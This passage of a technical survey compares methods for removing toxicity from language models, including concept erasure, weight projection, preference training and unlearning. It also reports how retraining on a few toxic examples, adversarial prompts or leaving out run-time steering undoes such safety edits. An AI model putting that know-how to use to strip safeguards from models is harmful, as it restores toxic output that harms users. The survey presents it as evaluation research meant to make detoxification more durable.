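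Adding unfinished sentences to the training data should reduce this mismatch. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, when they adapted INLP to reduce gender and religious bias in GPT-2's output. Their bias classifier, trained on simple template sentences, was 91.4% accurate on templates but only 52.7% on partial sentences. Adding varied real-world sentences to the training data raised accuracy on partial sentences to 60.4%, and adding partial sentences as well raised it to 62.5%.

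Variety therefore helped more than partial sentences did. *Representation Surgery* had both kinds of mismatch, because it fitted its edits to finished comments and applied them to unfinished continuations of web text. Using last tokens is probably only part of the explanation.

When several layers are edited, erasers fitted separately to the unedited model may fail together, because a change at one layer alters the states at every later layer. Belrose and colleagues solve this with "concept scrubbing", which fits and applies LEACE at the first layer, then repeats this at each later layer using the edited states. Their procedure runs on existing text, where the tokens stay the same. During generation, an edit can also change the next token and lead to contexts that the fitting data didn't cover.

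### A label and a choice among words

Whether an edit carries over also depends on the number of possible outputs. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether a classifier trained for another task, on vectors from which a concept had been erased, could still reveal that concept. Log-linear guardedness means that no log-linear classifier, such as logistic regression, can predict the concept from the vectors better than a constant guess.

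For a simplified family of classifiers, a second classifier with two labels, applied to the erased vectors, provably can't reveal the erased concept, such as gender. If its labels did reveal gender, another classifier of the same family could predict gender from them. The two classifiers in sequence would then amount to a single one that predicts gender from the erased vectors, which guardedness rules out. This argument doesn't work when the second classifier has more than two labels.

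Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has one coordinate $x$. In toxic contexts, $x$ is $1$ half the time and $-1$ the other half, while in benign contexts it is always $0$. Both classes have a mean of $0$, so linear guardedness already holds and LEACE would change nothing. Now let the output layer assign a logit of $4x$ to an insult token, $2$ to a harmless token and $-4x$ to a threat token.

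| State | Insult | Harmless word | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, $x = 1$ | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0003 |
| Benign, $x = 0$ | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 |
| Toxic, $x = -1$ | 0.0003 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The most probable word always identifies the class. Toxic contexts lead to an insult or threat 88% of the time and benign contexts 21% of the time, but the average logits are $(0, 2, 0)$ for both classes. The logits are a linear function of $x$, so they add no linear information about toxicity. The softmax is nonlinear and gives a toxic word a high probability when $x$ is far from zero in either direction.

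Guardedness doesn't even rule out better accuracy than a constant guess, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. If half the contexts are toxic, a rule that labels a state toxic when $x > 0.5$ is right 75% of the time.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same kind of leak in real vectors. They used a linear method to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then trained a classifier to assign labels that revealed as much as possible about gender. With four to eight labels, the classifier recovered gender perfectly. This is a worst case, since ordinary labels such as professions may reveal less.

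They reject the earlier claim that a language model's output layer, being linear, can't recover erased information. They didn't test toxicity or generated text, so it is an inference that linear erasure would fail this way at the output layer of a real model. The inference is plausible because a vocabulary has far more than eight labels, and different kinds of toxicity seem to lie in different directions. If the edit comes before the last layer, the remaining layers add further nonlinear steps that could recover the concept.

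Erasure can also fail when the concept is associated with what the model has to predict. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image representations, proves that if a task label and a concept are associated, linear guardedness can't hold both overall and within each task label unless the linear information about the task is also lost. In chest X-rays, for example, a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis, and after LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

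This may explain why the gender gap in BERT rose again after refitting, since the gap compares women and men within each profession. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes mean differences within each task label. In text generation, the next token takes the place of the diagnosis, and many tokens are associated with toxicity. By analogy, erasing toxicity overall could leave it detectable among contexts about the same subject, while making harmless words that often appear near insults harder to predict. These studies have not shown this for generation.

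### Removing a distinction and choosing a side

A fair profession classifier should treat men and women alike, so the erased vectors can end up anywhere as long as they end up together. For toxicity, where they end up matters a great deal, and Singh and colleagues warn that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might even write toxic text more often.

As a simple example of the risk, suppose the model chooses between a toxic word with logit $x$ and a harmless word with logit 0, where $x$ is $1$ in toxic contexts and $-1$ in benign ones. If $x$ is the state's only coordinate, LEACE always replaces it with its mean over the fitting data, which is 0 if half the examples are toxic. The table gives the probability of the toxic word.

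| Edit | Toxic contexts | Benign contexts | Average if 10% of contexts are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| LEACE, fitted to balanced data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean matching | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Erasure improves the toxic contexts but makes the much more common benign ones worse. Fitting LEACE to data with the right proportions would put every state at $-0.8$ and give an average of 0.31, almost the same as with no edit. This is consistent with the projections that reduced toxicity in practice, because the main tests used prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and moving a state toward the middle usually helps on such prompts.

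A language model may also need the distinction that an edit erases to make other predictions. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B, its loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Parts of speech affect almost every word, so erasing toxicity should do less damage, but a model still has to recognise an insult to respond to it properly.

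In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that removing the component of a state $h$ along the mean-difference direction $s$ is a special case of LEACE. With $s$ scaled to unit length, the edit is $h - (h \cdot s)s$, and it equals LEACE when the states have zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations.

Subtracting twice as much, $h - 2(h \cdot s)s$, reflects the state to the opposite side. LEACE-Switch extends this reflection to correlated data by doubling the term that LEACE subtracts. But a reflection works in both directions, so it would also move a benign state at $-1$ to $1$. When tested on an image generator, LEACE-Switch turned horses into motorcycles but also turned requested motorcycles into horses.

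MidSteer avoids the unwanted half of the swap. For a source concept with label $Z_1$ and a target concept with label $Z_2$, it finds the smallest affine edit that satisfies

$$\text{Cov}(AX + b,\, Z_1) = \text{Cov}(X,\, Z_2)$$

In other words, the edited states relate to the source label as the original states related to the target label. If $\Sigma_i = M\,\text{Cov}(X, Z_i)$, the solution is

$$A = I + M^{+}(\Sigma_2 - \Sigma_1)\,\Sigma_1^{+} M, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[X] - A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$$

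If $Z_2$ is constant, its covariance is zero and the formula reduces to LEACE.

Gaintseva and colleagues used the three methods to move Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity toward helpfulness on toxic prompts. At a strength setting of 5, MidSteer lowered the Detoxify score from 0.371 to 0.281, LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346, and the simple reflection raised it to 0.380. The simple reflection also cut the score for preserving unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, from 8.46 to 3.11, while MidSteer left it at 8.48. The proof that MidSteer makes the smallest possible change applies at a strength of 1, but the paper's main results are for strengths of 3 and 5. Its toxicity comparison also doesn't include the edits from *Representation Surgery*.

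A nonlinear alternative comes from Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their encoder $e$ turns a vector $x$ into an erased version $z$, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds $x$ from $z$ and the concept label $c$. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - d(e(x), c) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z, c)$$

averaged over the data. HSIC measures statistical dependence and, with suitable settings, is zero only if $z$ and $c$ are independent. For erasure, one uses $z$. For steering, one decodes $z$ with a different label, so a toxic state would go in and its non-toxic counterpart would come out.

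If the reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is independent of the concept $c$, even a nonlinear classifier can't recover $c$ from $z$. The proof also assumes that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, which is doubtful for toxicity because a threat is toxic largely because of what it says. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small departures from independence did little harm, but they tested the method on representations with classifiers, not on generated text.

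### One decision and repeated feedback

If an edit fails in a classifier, one prediction is wrong, but in a generator the error stays in the context. Liang and colleagues provide evidence on both the cost and the benefit of repeated edits. At each step, they compute one set of next-token probabilities $\hat p$ after applying the INLP projection and another, $p^*$, without it. They then mix the two:

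$$p(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \alpha_t\, \hat p(v) + (1 - \alpha_t)\, p^*(v)$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ depends on the most likely next tokens. It is high when the bias-sensitive words among them lie far along the bias directions, so the method intervenes less when there is little risk. Setting $\alpha_t = 1$ at every step gives full INLP.

The comparison used StereoSet, a benchmark that scores language quality and stereotyping separately. A stereotype score of 50 means no preference for the stereotyped answer. On religion, GPT-2 scored 88.5 for quality and 58.0 for stereotypes. Full INLP lowered these scores to 82.8 and 55.9, while the adaptive mixture scored 89.1 and 54.6.

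Training the projection for half as long improved both scores for full INLP, to 86.6 and 50.2, and the mixture reached 88.6 and 50.0. According to Liang and colleagues, stronger erasure probably did worse on both scores because an accurate bias classifier also relies on information about the context, which the projection then deletes.

Feedback from earlier tokens can also help. Liang and colleagues report that after they corrected the first sensitive token in a text, the rest was much less biased even without further edits. If toxicity behaves the same way, an edit needs to be most reliable near the start of a continuation. An edit fitted to the last tokens of finished comments is a poor match for this, because it is fitted to states where the text is already complete.

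### The language model as a classifier

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) challenge the sharp division between classifiers and generators. A language model estimates how likely a text is to follow a given description. By Bayes' rule, it therefore also estimates how well the description fits the text, which makes it a classifier. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses this to remove a model's knowledge of a subject.

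ELM compares two descriptions. One, $c_-$, attributes the text to an expert in the unwanted subject, such as bioweapons, and the other, $c_+$, attributes it to a novice. The target probabilities for the next token are

$$p_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{p(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$, a word that is four times as likely from the expert as from the novice keeps a quarter of its original weight before rescaling. The formula adds $\eta\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$ to the logits, as DExperts does, but uses two prompts instead of two fine-tuned models. ELM then trains small additions to the model's early layers to reproduce these probabilities, so the finished model works without the prompts.

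ELM lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on multiple-choice biosecurity questions from 64.4% to 29.7% (guessing would give 25%). The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 56.6%. Gandikota and colleagues didn't test toxicity, but their results show that classification can guide the removal of a concept from a generator.

Representation edits made for classifiers have to change to work during generation. ELM classifies every possible next token in an unfinished text, rather than cleaning one vector and passing it on. It defines its target in terms of the probabilities after the softmax. It also has a direction, from expert to novice, instead of only removing the difference between them.

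Feedback could still make smaller models incoherent when they were prompted about the erased subject. Gandikota and colleagues corrected this by letting the model generate text with the edited probabilities and then training it on that text. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B stayed fluent without the extra step.

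## Can toxicity be trained or cut out of the weights?

Steering and decoding-time methods run alongside a model, so anyone who downloads an open model can leave them out. A change to the weights adds no computation per token and leaves no separate component to switch off. But it affects every prompt, including those with no risk of toxicity, and anyone who has the weights can train them again. Evaluations of weight changes therefore also need to test whether the toxicity returns after further training.

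### Preference training

The usual baseline is DPO, which leaves a model's toxic vectors in place but makes them less active. Let $x_p$ be a prompt, $x_r$ a harmless continuation and $x_f$ a toxic one. For a continuation $x$, let

$$\Delta(x) = \log \frac{\pi(x \mid x_p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid x_p)}$$

be the change in its log-probability since training began, where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the frozen original. DPO minimises

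$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(x_r) - \Delta(x_f)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the gap between the two continuations widens, whichever of them moves.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) drops the harmless half of the pair and minimises

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(x_f)\big)$$

The push against the toxic text is proportional to $2\sigma(\beta\Delta(x_f))$, which is 1 at the start of training. With $\beta = 0.5$, it drops to about 0.013 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 10. Without this decrease, training would keep pushing down text that the model already almost never writes, and would damage the model's other output. Developers usually also train on harmless text to further protect against this damage.

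Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared DPO and NPO on the challenging prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. In GPT-2 Medium, average toxicity fell from 0.513 to 0.224 with DPO and 0.230 with NPO. In Gemma-2B, it fell from 0.486 to 0.244 with DPO but only to 0.439 with NPO. Both methods adjust the probabilities of whole continuations without constraining the hidden states that produce them.

### Projecting toxic directions out of the feed-forward blocks

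Weight projection changes the model without any training. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, do this with ProFS (projection filter for subspaces), which finds toxic directions from the differences between matched sentences. Before extracting the $k$ strongest directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, it removes from each difference the component along $\mu$, the mean non-toxic embedding. It then replaces the output matrix $W$ of the feed-forward block in each chosen layer with

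$$W' = (I - P)\,W, \qquad P = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j v_j^{\top}$$

Since $P(I - P) = 0$, the edited block can no longer add anything along the toxic directions, however active its neurons are. Attention heads and unedited layers can still add to those directions, whereas a steering projection removes their contributions too.

Removing the component along $\mu$ protects common words, because $\mu$ in GPT-2 corresponded to commas, hyphens and words such as "the" and "in" when viewed through the logit lens. The first two directions promoted obscenities, but the third and fourth promoted words such as "disclaimer" and "empire", so a larger $k$ would remove ordinary content.

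Uppaal and colleagues found that ProFS needs far less data than DPO and copes better with wrong labels. The algebra explains much of the second result. If $t_i$ is the difference for pair $i$, the directions depend only on

$$\sum_i t_i t_i^{\top}$$

Swapping the labels of a pair turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, which leaves this sum unchanged, so wrong labels can affect ProFS only through $\mu$. In DPO, every mislabelled pair trains the model to prefer the toxic text.

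The paper also describes ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. At the first step, the trained model and its reference are still identical, so DPO weights every pair equally. In a simplified model, its gradient follows the sum of the differences between toxic and non-toxic examples, including their noise. ProFS starts from similar differences but keeps only the directions that many pairs share. The comparison doesn't extend to a full training run, where the weights of the pairs change at every step.

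### Damping the output matrix

EigenShift edits a single matrix, the one that turns the final hidden state into logits. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, decompose this matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in hidden-state space, $u_i$ is a list with one number per vocabulary token, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly the direction affects the logits. They let the model generate text, mark its toxic tokens with a classifier, and collect the hidden states from which it predicted them. For each direction, they compute

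$$\delta_i = \text{mean}(v_i \cdot h \mid \text{toxic}) - \text{mean}(v_i \cdot h \mid \text{non-toxic})$$

and multiply $\sigma_i$ by a factor $\alpha < 1$ for the directions with the highest $\delta_i$. This is the last-layer steering projection with strength $1 - \alpha$, stored permanently in the output matrix. The difference is that the directions must be singular vectors of $W$. They depend on how the matrix stretches hidden states, not on toxicity, so the toxic words may be spread over many of them.

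The selection rule keeps the directions with the highest $\delta_i$, so it can also miss a direction that is just as closely tied to toxicity but has a negative $\delta_i$. The sign of $\delta_i$ is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves $W$ unchanged. Ranking the directions by $|\delta_i|$ would avoid this problem.

EigenShift's results vary a lot between models. It lowered toxicity from 11.1% to 4.7% in Llama-2 and from 9.7% to 3.2% in Falcon-7B, but only from 8.8% to 8.0% in GPT-2 XL. Perplexity rose from 6.2 to 9.8 in Llama-2 and barely changed in the other two. The neuron-damping method from *Whispering Experts* lowered Llama-2's toxicity slightly further, to 3.6%, but tripled its perplexity to 19.3.

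An example in the paper suggests that EigenShift mainly replaces words. The prompt begins a news-style sentence about the alleged ringleader of a group. The original model continued with men who had allegedly raped a 15-year-old girl, and the edited model wrote that they were allegedly involved in her assault. Both sentences have the same subject, and neither is hostile to anyone.

### One subspace for all layers

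GLOSS, the method of Duan and colleagues, filters the directions first and, unlike ProFS, removes the same ones from every edited layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract candidate directions from each layer as in ProFS, using 500 sentence pairs.
2. Read each candidate through the logit lens and score it by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of offensive words.
3. Keep the candidates that score well above average. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for 75% or 80% of the variation among them.
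4. Project these directions out of the feed-forward output matrices, with the same $P$ in every edited layer.

The threshold in step 3 is the mean score plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the mean were 0.10, the standard deviation 0.15 and the multiple 2, a direction would need more than 40% of its top tokens on the list to exceed it. The final subspace had between 5 and 14 dimensions in the six models tested, less than 0.5% of the hidden state's dimensions.

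The table gives average Detoxify scores on the challenging prompts, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets.

| Model | No edit | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 (11.9) | 0.368 (12.9) | 0.277 (14.7) | 0.262 (14.0) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 (10.6) | 0.392 (11.3) | 0.317 (12.5) | 0.253 (11.4) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 (9.7) | 0.292 (9.9) | 0.227 (10.8) | 0.214 (10.1) |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 (13.2) | 0.367 (14.0) | 0.374 (14.5) | 0.283 (14.3) |
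| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 (9.7) | 0.275 (10.7) | 0.296 (11.6) | 0.245 (11.2) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.424 (15.8) | 0.291 (15.2) | 0.231 (18.8) | 0.228 (17.4) |

GLOSS left less toxicity than ProFS in all six models and had lower perplexity. The toxicity gap was largest in GPT-J. On a second set of prompts, chosen as likely to provoke toxic text, GLOSS cut Qwen3-8B's toxicity score from 0.614 to 0.134, while ProFS cut it to 0.388.

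The filter accounts for much of this. Without it, Qwen3-8B's toxicity on the challenging prompts was 0.298 instead of 0.253, and perplexity was 15.2 instead of 11.4. Editing from the earliest layers upward removed the most toxicity but sharply raised perplexity, so Duan and colleagues start between layer 6 and layer 20, depending on the model. GLOSS needs a few hundred pairs to work well. Qwen3-8B's toxicity was 0.428 with 50 pairs, 0.326 with 200 and 0.253 with 500, with almost no further reduction at 2,000.

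The comparison with DPO is less convincing. The DPO models were trained on only 2,000 pairs, and toxicity in Qwen3-8B fell by just 13%. Lee and colleagues used more than ten times as many pairs, and their DPO run cut GPT-2 Medium's toxicity by more than half. GLOSS also had a strong competitor that doesn't change the weights. In that method, Qwen3-8B checked its own output and tried again if it classified the text as harmful, which gave a toxicity of 0.243. The method needs extra generation and returns a refusal if the retries fail.

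Because GLOSS scores directions using a list of offensive words, it is likely to miss contempt or threats in ordinary language. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a classifier could replace the list. They scored only the first ten tokens of each continuation, which favours a method aimed at individual words. GLOSS kept toxicity lower than the other methods did under adversarial prompts, but they didn't test whether its effect lasts after retraining.

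### Erasing toxicity token by token

REPO, a method by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, combines DPO's paired data with the adversarial erasure of SURE, their earlier method for image classifiers. It uses the pairs from Lee and colleagues' DPO experiment. Let $s_r$ be a prompt followed by its harmless continuation $x_r$, and $s_f$ the same prompt followed by its toxic continuation $x_f$.

One part of the training keeps harmless text as it was. At every token of $s_r$, it compares the next-token probabilities of the edited model, $\pi^t$, with those of the frozen original:

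$$L_{\text{retain}} = \frac{1}{|s_r|}\sum_{t} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}^t(s_r)\,\|\,\pi^t(s_r)\big)$$

Ordinary training on $x_r$ would reward only the token that comes next, whereas this loss preserves the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

The other part erases the difference between toxic and harmless text. A small discriminator reads the hidden state of one token after the last transformer block and estimates the probability $q_t(s)$ that the token comes from a toxic sequence. With $d(s) = 1$ for toxic sequences and $0$ for harmless ones, its loss is the average cross-entropy over tokens:

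$$L_{\text{dom}} = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t} \text{BCE}\big(q_t(s),\, d(s)\big)$$

The discriminator learns to lower $L_{\text{dom}}$, while the language model learns to lower

$$\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{dom}}$$

and so to make the discriminator fail. As in SURE, a gradient reversal layer between the two lets both train in the same pass. The $L_{\text{retain}}$ term also determines which side moves. Harmless states have to keep producing the original predictions, so the easiest way to remove the difference is to move the toxic states toward them.

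Erasure at this point affects generation because the final hidden state determines the logits. If a state in a toxic continuation equals one in a harmless continuation, the next-token probabilities are also equal.

Matching the full distributions of states is a stronger condition than matching their means, which is what LEACE guarantees. If the distributions match, no function of the state can separate them, whether linear or not. But REPO only approximates a match. Its discriminator has just 16 hidden units and sees one token at a time, so the states may still differ in ways it can't detect.

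The pairing also limits where the erasure can act. Both sequences start with the same prompt, so the prompt's hidden states are identical in both, including the one that predicts the first word of the continuation. The discriminator can't distinguish identical states, so the erasure term doesn't directly train the model to choose a harmless first word. It acts directly only after a toxic continuation has begun, by making the following predictions resemble those in harmless text. Any effect on the first toxic word must come from weight changes that carry over to other contexts.

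The results fit this reading. In GPT-2 Small, perplexity on the toxic continuations rose from 18.1 to 70.8, while perplexity on the harmless ones stayed about the same. Many of the challenging prompts already contain toxic words, so the model begins its continuations in the kind of context that REPO trains on.

### Which parts of REPO matter

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small with several objectives to separate the effects of the method's parts. The table gives average Perspective scores for the toxic half of the paired data and for the challenging prompts, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

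| Training | Toxicity, paired data | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary training on harmless text | 0.237 | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style objective | 0.202 | 0.375 | 34.0 |
| REPO with a linear discriminator | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 |

Training on harmless continuations alone did little to reduce toxicity and raised perplexity by more than half. These continuations came from greedy decoding, which tends to produce repetitive text, so a model trained on them becomes worse at predicting Wikipedia text. REPO uses the same continuations without this damage, probably because $L_{\text{retain}}$ preserves the original probabilities instead of rewarding the greedy choice.

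REPO left about half as much toxicity as the SURE-style objective. The two-layer discriminator also reduced toxicity more than a linear one, at almost the same perplexity. The hidden states therefore held some information about toxicity that a linear discriminator missed, though most of the reduction didn't depend on that information.

Judging each token separately also helped. When the discriminator instead received averages over short segments of text, the balance between toxicity and fluency became worse. With single tokens, REPO changed the hidden states mainly at the toxic words and in the deeper layers, but with segments the changes spread to neighbouring words. The discriminator cannot tell from an average which word was toxic, so the training signal reaches every word in the segment. The comparison of hidden states comes from a single example prompt.

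In the same kind of comparison, DPO and NPO made smaller changes than REPO, spread over many tokens and layers. Two other methods also train on hidden states. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states of unwanted text toward a random direction, and its changes were scattered across tokens and layers. Circuit breakers push those states away from their original direction, and the changes covered whole layers. Pushing states toward a random direction also doesn't teach the model anything sensible to write instead. RMU raised perplexity on toxic continuations from 18 to 2,080, and its output on toxic prompts was mostly unintelligible.

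### Does the toxicity come back?

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then retrained the detoxified models for three epochs on ten toxic examples from the paired data. The table gives toxicity on the challenging prompts before and after this retraining, averaged over three runs. The original models scored 0.513 and 0.486.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, before | GPT-2 Medium, after | Gemma-2B, before | Gemma-2B, after |
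|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

After retraining on ten toxic examples, REPO had the lowest toxicity in both models. In GPT-2 Medium, this retraining raised the toxicity score by 29% of the amount REPO had removed, compared with 46% for DPO and 52% for NPO. REPO's changes are therefore more durable than those of preference training, but not permanent. The model trained with circuit breakers ended up much more toxic than the original GPT-2 Medium. The same ten examples might make the original model more toxic too, and without a score for that, one can't separate toxicity that came back from toxicity the model learned during retraining. Retraining on harmless text hardly changed the score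 for any method.

Adversarial prompts produced a much larger gap between the methods. They raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity to 0.660 with DPO and 0.347 with NPO, but only from 0.206 to 0.208 with REPO. The researchers also tried to cancel each method's effect on the hidden states while the model was running. REPO's advantage over DPO then almost disappeared in GPT-2 Medium (0.308 versus 0.315), but in Gemma, REPO stayed at 0.217.

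These tests cover three models, the largest with 2 billion parameters. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues chose small models so that they could analyse every layer and token. They expect the method to work on larger models but haven't tested it on them. REPO also needs a toxic and a harmless continuation for every prompt. In these tests, a toxicity probe guided the generation of the toxic continuations, so they probably contain a lot of swearing and little polite contempt. An attack with ten examples is also weak, since anyone who has the weights can collect thousands of toxic comments.

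### RepSelect and the location of the change

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) explains why retraining restores so much. It covers unlearning in general, which means making a model lose particular knowledge or behaviour. Each training token changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors, the activation $a$ that enters the matrix and the gradient $g$ that comes back from the loss. The researchers found that the 50 strongest directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on text about hazardous biology also accounted for 36% of the variance in its activations on harmless biology text. These directions represented common words and general terms such as "virus" and "RNA". More specific hazardous content appeared in weaker directions.

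Standard unlearning methods and retraining both concentrate their changes in the strong directions. Within the directions analysed, the top 50 received 34% of the retraining update and 33% to 41% of the update from each of four standard unlearning methods. Retraining easily reverses this kind of unlearning, which also damages general ability because harmless text uses the same directions.

RepSelect moves the change into the weaker directions. It first trains a small temporary add-on on the unwanted text, so that the behaviour shows clearly. It then adds up the gradients that would make this text less likely and uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions $v_i$, with singular values $\lambda_i$. It shrinks the strongest 512 according to

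$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

and treats the output side in the same way. With singular values of 10, 2 and 1, for example, the three components keep 10%, 50% and 100% of their size. RepSelect then makes a single update to the weights and discards the add-on. Only about 6% of its update fell in the top 50 directions.

ProFS and GLOSS can target the strongest directions because they analyse differences between matched toxic and harmless sentences, which mostly cancels out the shared content. RepSelect analyses the unwanted text alone, so its strongest directions consist largely of shared content.

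Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with other methods, including NPO and RMU, on three models of up to 15.7 billion parameters and five datasets. None of the datasets measures rude language directly. The closest contains replies that encourage or describe animal abuse, and another contains flattery. All methods had the same limit on how far they could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. After ten epochs of retraining on similar examples, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method in every combination of model and dataset.

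The ratios are large partly because the competitors' reductions had almost vanished. On animal abuse, RepSelect's reduction was about 13% per token, which Sondej and colleagues point out compounds to a factor of $0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$ over a 50-token answer. But that figure applies to one particular answer, and the model could write an equally abusive one in other words. RepSelect's effect on animal abuse also faded with retraining, as the probability per token in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.128 to 0.178.

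No shared test compares REPO and RepSelect, and their scores measure different things. RepSelect was tested against much heavier retraining, with 371 examples of animal abuse compared with ten toxic examples for REPO. RepSelect also needs less data, since the tested version used no harmless counterparts and ten examples gave more than half of the full effect on animal abuse.

The two papers also explain durability differently. REPO moves the weights further from their original values than DPO or NPO does, and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues cite earlier work that linked larger distances to greater resistance. Sondej and colleagues argue that the location of a change matters more than its size. Measuring how much of REPO's update falls in the strongest directions would help decide between these explanations. A low share would support Sondej and colleagues' explanation, while a high share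 would suggest that a large enough change can last even where retraining is most effective.

### Can the edited model still recognise toxicity?

A chat model has to recognise an insult to answer it sensibly, and some developers use language models as moderators. EigenShift is unlikely to damage this ability to recognise toxicity because it leaves every hidden state on a given text unchanged, so a probe can detect toxicity from them exactly as well as before. Shaik and colleagues also argue that detecting and generating toxicity depend on separate parts of the model, because toxicity is easiest to classify from layers about 60% to 80% of the way up a generator. But this doesn't show that the model generates text without using the information in those layers.

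REPO has the opposite aim. It trains the model until toxic and harmless tokens look alike. In principle, some ability to recognise toxicity could survive, because the discriminator reads the output of the last block, which never enters the cache, and a toxic word may still be recognisable in the lower layers. But REPO also changed several deep layers below the last one, and those changes reach the cache.

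The published tests don't settle whether a model edited with REPO can still recognize toxic text. Gemma-2B's accuracy on a broad set of exam questions was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after it, but few such questions depend on noticing an insult. A direct test would need an instruction-tuned model to label the same comments before and after the edit, because GPT-2 and the base version of Gemma don't reliably follow instructions.

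## How far can the reported toxicity scores be trusted?

Almost every comparison of detoxification methods depends on scores from an automatic classifier, usually Perspective API. Within one study, where the same version of the classifier scores every method's output, the scores are a reasonable guide to which method works better. Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other, even if the papers name the same model, prompts and measures.

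The table gives four papers' figures for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic prompts, with expected maximum toxicity first and toxicity probability second.

| Method | Liu and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Ko and colleagues | *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 / 0.520 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.327 / 0.191 | 0.385 / 0.254 |
| PPLM | 0.520 / 0.518 | 0.38 / 0.24 | 0.376 / 0.240 | 0.520 / 0.518 |
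| GeDi | 0.363 / 0.217 | 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.242 / 0.055 | 0.363 / 0.217 |
| DExperts | 0.314 / 0.128 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.201 / 0.021 | 0.314 / 0.128 |

Comparing scores across columns could make DExperts, at 0.314, look hardly better than no detoxification, at 0.327. Comparisons within a column can also mislead. In the last column, PPLM seems to double GPT-2's toxicity probability, although Liu and colleagues, who ran both, found almost no difference. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* lists a newer score for GPT-2 beside figures for the other methods that are identical to those from 2021. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) also repeats the 2021 figures for PPLM and GeDi.

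Ko and colleagues took their figures for older methods from Deng and Raffel's paper on RAD, but scored unmodified GPT-2 themselves later. PPLM therefore looks worse than GPT-2 in their table too. They warn that the figures may come from different versions of Perspective.

### A scorer that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrains Perspective from time to time, doesn't announce every update and doesn't let users choose an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 in the published scores, which date from 2020, to 11,676. This is a drop of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%.

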